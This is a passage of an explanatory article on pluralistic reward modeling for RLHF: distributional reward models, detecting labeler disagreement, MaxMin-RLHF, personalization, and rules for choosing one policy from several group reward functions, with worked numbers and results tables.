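Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that output a distribution. In the simplest version, each response gets an average score μ and a standard deviation sd, which measures how widely its scores vary. A comparison works as if each response drew a score at random from its own bell curve and the higher score won:

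P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(sd(A)² + sd(B)²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose A and B both have an average score of 3, but A has a standard deviation of 0.5 and B has one of 2. The formula gives each a 50% chance of beating the other. Two other responses, C and D, have averages of 2 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A beats C 92% of the time and D 8% of the time, while B beats C 69% of the time and D 31%. If C and D appear equally often, A and B each win half of their comparisons, so an ordinary reward model gives them the same score despite their different spreads.

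Most responses appear in only one comparison, so the model has to learn the spread from similar responses. Zhang and colleagues get more information from each pair by using how strongly labelers preferred one response. Their model predicts a tie if the two drawn scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a strong preference if they differ by more. Training brings the predicted share of each answer closer to its share among the labelers' answers. The table shows the predictions for two pairs in which both responses have the same average score (author's own arithmetic).

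| Standard deviation of each response | Tie | Slight preference, each side | Strong preference, each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 22% | 2% |
| 2 | 14% | 13% | 30% |

This example treats the two scores as unrelated. In training, Zhang and colleagues allow them to be correlated, because a labeler is likely to judge two similar responses alike.

### Detecting diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The standard models favored one response in diverging pairs almost as decisively as in pairs where labelers agreed. One of these models was trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings. Its predicted ratings for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when labelers agreed on a winner, 1.34 when labelers strongly preferred opposite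 responses, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie.

Training the Bradley-Terry model on every individual label made it less confident in general, but it still treated diverging pairs much like agreed ones. On MultiPref, its predicted probability for the response it favored fell from 79% to 67% when labelers agreed on a winner and from 66% to 58% when they agreed on a tie.

The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model rates a random pair that strongly divides labelers as more divisive than a random pair that doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the standard models, they treated a small score gap as a sign of a divisive pair.

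| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Distribution, trained on winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Distribution, trained with ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
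| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 0.16 over standard reward models in detecting disagreement. That matches the difference between 0.458 and 0.615 on MultiPref, and the difference between the five-rating model and the standard models on HelpSteer2. Their model that predicts a distribution over scores improved detection by only about 0.1 on HelpSteer2. The standard models may have fallen below 0.5 because pairs that labelers agree are tied also have small score gaps, so using small gaps to find disagreement selects the wrong pairs.

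An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for filtering data. Suppose 110 of 1,000 pairs strongly divide labelers, as in MultiPref, and a developer sets the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of the other 890. If the model's divisiveness scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, it would flag only about 21 of the 110 divisive pairs, along with 89 of the others (author's arithmetic).

The experiment also doesn't show that training a language model on these rewards would make it serve people better. Zhang and colleagues didn't train one, but they suggest doing so as future work. A developer would still have to decide what the language model should do when a reward model flags a pair.

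One option is to score each response by the low end of its distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this in their jailbreak test. An ordinary reward model trained on mixed labels preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. A model that output a probability for each of several possible scores preferred it in 32.1% of pairs when they used the average score, but in only 13.4% when they used the 1st-percentile score, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. These results also cover only reward models. The same rule would penalize any response with a wide spread of scores, including harmless ones that some people love.

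### Why spread doesn't reveal its cause

A distributional model combines random errors, drift and differences between people into one spread. Suppose half of the scores for a response are 7 and half are 3, which gives an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Labelers compare it with another response that everyone always scores at 5. Lukewarm, drifting and divided pools like those described earlier could all produce these scores:

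| Pool | Same choice a day later | Same choice in the other half of the project | Useful reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each labeler gives 7 or 3 at random every time | 50% | 50% | Make the task clearer |
| Everyone gives 7 in the first half and 3 in the second | 100% | 0% | Decide which standard to keep |
| Half of the labelers always give 7 and half always give 3 | 100% | 100% | Consider serving the two groups differently |

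A distributional model trained on single labels would learn the same spread whether labelers contradicted themselves, changed over time or differed from one another. Repeated labels from the same people can help distinguish these causes, even when they are mixed. If a response's scores have a variance of 4, and each labeler's scores vary around her own average with a variance of 1, stable differences between people account for the other 3. A reward model could then output separate spreads for differences between people and variation within each person's scores. A developer could use them to avoid responses that divide people without also avoiding those that are merely hard to judge.

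### Separate reward functions for groups

A spread doesn't show which labelers prefer which response. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a separate reward function for each group of labelers, without knowing in advance who belongs to which group. They start with several reward functions and assign each labeler to the one that best predicts her choices. Then they retrain each function on the choices of the labelers assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.

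The first experiment trained a single reward model on the pooled choices of all the labelers, without dividing them into groups. GPT-4 simulated the labelers, who had two opposing sets of preferences.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority labelers, the single reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. When the researchers trained two reward functions on an evenly divided set of simulated labelers, the method had sorted every labeler into the right group after four rounds. Human labelers would be harder to sort, because the researchers had simulated two distinct types and set the number of groups to two, whereas real preferences may vary gradually or divide people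 differently from one topic to the next. The method also doesn't suit a labeler whose preferences change over time, because it assigns all of her choices to one group.

A small group may not provide enough labels to train its own reward function. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) address this in *SharedRep-RLHF* by learning a few common traits from everyone's labels and weighting them separately for each group. If the traits were accuracy, brevity and warmth, a small group's labels would only have to determine the weight of each.

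### Reward functions for individual labelers

The same idea works for individuals. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modeling, in which all labelers share a small set of reward functions and each labeler has their own weights for combining them. Once the shared functions are fixed, a new person's weights can be estimated from only a few comparisons.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer what a labeler likes from some of her other choices. A network called an encoder turns these choices into a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that describes her preferences. The reward model then takes z as an extra input, and its loss for one label is

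loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) + KL[q(z | her other choices), p(z)]

where q is the encoder's distribution, p is a starting distribution that is the same for everyone, and KL measures how far q has moved away from p. The loss is an average over values of z drawn from q. The KL term discourages the encoder from reading too much into a few choices. It can also contribute to the opposite problem, in which everyone gets nearly the same z and the reward model stops distinguishing between people. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows examples of this failure, called posterior collapse.

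*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether one model can infer a new person's reward function from a few choices in its input. A simpler approach is to blend an estimate for the individual with the estimate for the whole pool. *PEBS* (2026) gives the standard weight for the individual estimate as

weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between people and V is the uncertainty in one person's estimate. Suppose τ² is 1 and ten comparisons leave V at 1. The individual estimate then gets half of the weight. With 90 comparisons, V falls to about 0.11 and the weight rises to 90%.

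Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that a personalized model can improve on a pooled one only up to the limit set by each person's consistency. If a labeler chooses the response she usually favors 80% of the time, even a perfect model of her can't predict more than 80% of her choices. If a pooled model predicts 75%, personalization can add at most 5 percentage points.

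Dong and colleagues compared eight personalization methods on three datasets. Two of the datasets contain simulated users who never contradict themselves, so results on them overstate what personalization could achieve for real people. The third contains choices by five labelers who compared summaries for OpenAI, and how often they contradict themselves is unknown. The majority vote matched each labeler's choices 81% to 87% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement.

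### A personalized model can fit a passing state

Poddar and colleagues note that the choices their encoder needs are easy to get because labelers often work in batches. But a whole batch may come from one session. Suppose a labeler usually likes short and long responses equally, but is in a hurry one evening and picks the short one in eight of ten pairs. Someone with a lasting preference for short responses could easily make the same ten choices. The encoder would give both people the same z, and the reward model would keep predicting that the hurried labeler prefers short responses.

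Repeating some pairs that same evening wouldn't reveal the mistake, because she would still be in a hurry, so the developer would need choices from another day. This risk follows from how the method works, but only an experiment could show how common it is. A developer could give the encoder choices from one session, then test its predictions on other pairs from that session and on pairs from a month later. If accuracy is much lower on the later pairs, the model has partly learned a mood or an old standard. Drawing the encoder's examples from several sessions would reduce the problem, and giving more weight to recent sessions would help with drift.

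### Choosing one policy from several reward functions

Once a developer has several reward functions, it still has to decide how the language model, which researchers call the policy, should respond. Suppose 70% of users prefer detail and 30% prefer brevity, and their reward functions give three possible answers these scores:

| Answer | Score from the 70% | Score from the 30% | Average over all users | Lower of the two scores |
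|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 2 |
| Medium | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Brief | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 3 |

**Maximizing the average** selects the detailed answer. The main objection is that comparisons don't put different people's scores on a common scale. If the 30% contradict themselves less often than the 70%, their choices will produce larger score gaps even if they don't care more. Doubling their scores would make the brief answer win, with an average of 7.5 (author's own arithmetic). Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of rewards can vary widely between users. They limit the scores to a fixed range, which helps with training but doesn't show how much each person cares.

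If a developer pools the labels without separating them by labeler, the average across labelers may be impossible to recover, as with the two evenly split populations described earlier. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that any method's estimate can be arbitrarily far from the true average, even with only two labelers and two responses.

A developer can avoid scores by looking for a policy that no other policy would beat in a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues describe this approach, called Nash learning from human feedback. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy gives each of the three responses some of the time. Under certain assumptions, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller loss in average value. But if one response beats every other by majority vote, the policy always gives that response, however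 large the minority that dislikes it.

**Helping the worst-off group** selects the medium answer, because the lower of its two scores is higher than the lower score of either other answer. Chakraborty and colleagues train the policy this way, at each step finding the group with the lowest reward and adjusting the policy in its favor. In one test, the resulting model beat the untrained starting model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's preferences and 60.0% judged by the second group's. Models trained with a single reward won 56.0% and 52.0% when the reward came from an even mix of labelers, and 55.1% and 45.1% when the mix was 10:1. The even mix is probably the fairer comparison, because the two group reward functions seem to have come from evenly divided labelers. The test used only 50 prompts, so the 8-point difference for the second group could be chance.

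The strongest objection is that the rule gives the most influence to the group with the lowest score, which may be low only because the developer measured it badly. Comparisons show the gaps between a group's scores but don't set a zero point. If all the scores from the 30% were 4 points lower, that group's preferences would be the same, but the rule would pick the brief answer instead of the medium one.

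Small groups also have the least accurate reward functions, because those are learned from the fewest labels. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of Chakraborty's experiments with smaller minorities and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before the rule served it nearly as well as it served the majority. In their tests, sharing traits between groups raised the win rate by up to 20%.

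Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences narrow down the choice of response the least. Labelers who answer at random have that property too, so the rule could protect a group that is merely inconsistent.

Training with several rewards also has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) notes that competing objectives can make training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

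**Personalizing the policy** would give each group its favorite answer and raise the average score in the table to 8.3. Dong and colleagues found that performance can differ by up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagree. The best method, which combined personal and shared preferences, performed up to 6% better than a separate reward model for each person.

The strongest objection to personalization is that a model can become less safe or less capable as it adapts to one person. Dong and colleagues found that personalizing reward models lowered their scores on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%. Personalization also can't settle disagreements about what a model should do for everyone. If a labeler thinks a model should refuse a request no matter who makes it, giving her a model that refuses doesn't address her concern about other users.

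Judging how well a response fits a particular user still seems difficult. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had people rate each response's general quality separately from how well it met a particular user's needs, so that a well-written response wouldn't automatically count as a personal one. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores for personalized responses had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, about the same as the stronger AI judges' scores. The trained raters agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how high that correlation could go. The paper suggests that the user should ideally be the judge.

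**Asking the user** lets the model avoid guessing. If someone asks whether to give a gold or silver necklace, the model can ask about the recipient. It can also cover several readings of a question in one answer, as in Chua and colleagues' example of the two dates for Malaysia's independence.

The main objection is that many disagreements aren't about what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues used their five-rating model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark based on real requests to AI systems. The disagreement was about whether to comply in 21 of them, and the request was unclear in only 8. If asked to clarify, someone who makes a harmful request will confirm that he wants an answer.

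Asking clarifying questions also takes the user's time, and AI judges may discourage it even when it would help. In a separate set of unclear prompts, a judge gave clarifying questions an average of 6.94 out of 10 and answers that covered several readings 8.48. In WildBench, models that asked for clarification lost in 5 of 6 cases. The researchers didn't ask users whether they minded the questions, so these scores show only what the judges preferred. If developers use such scores as rewards, they may train models to stop asking.
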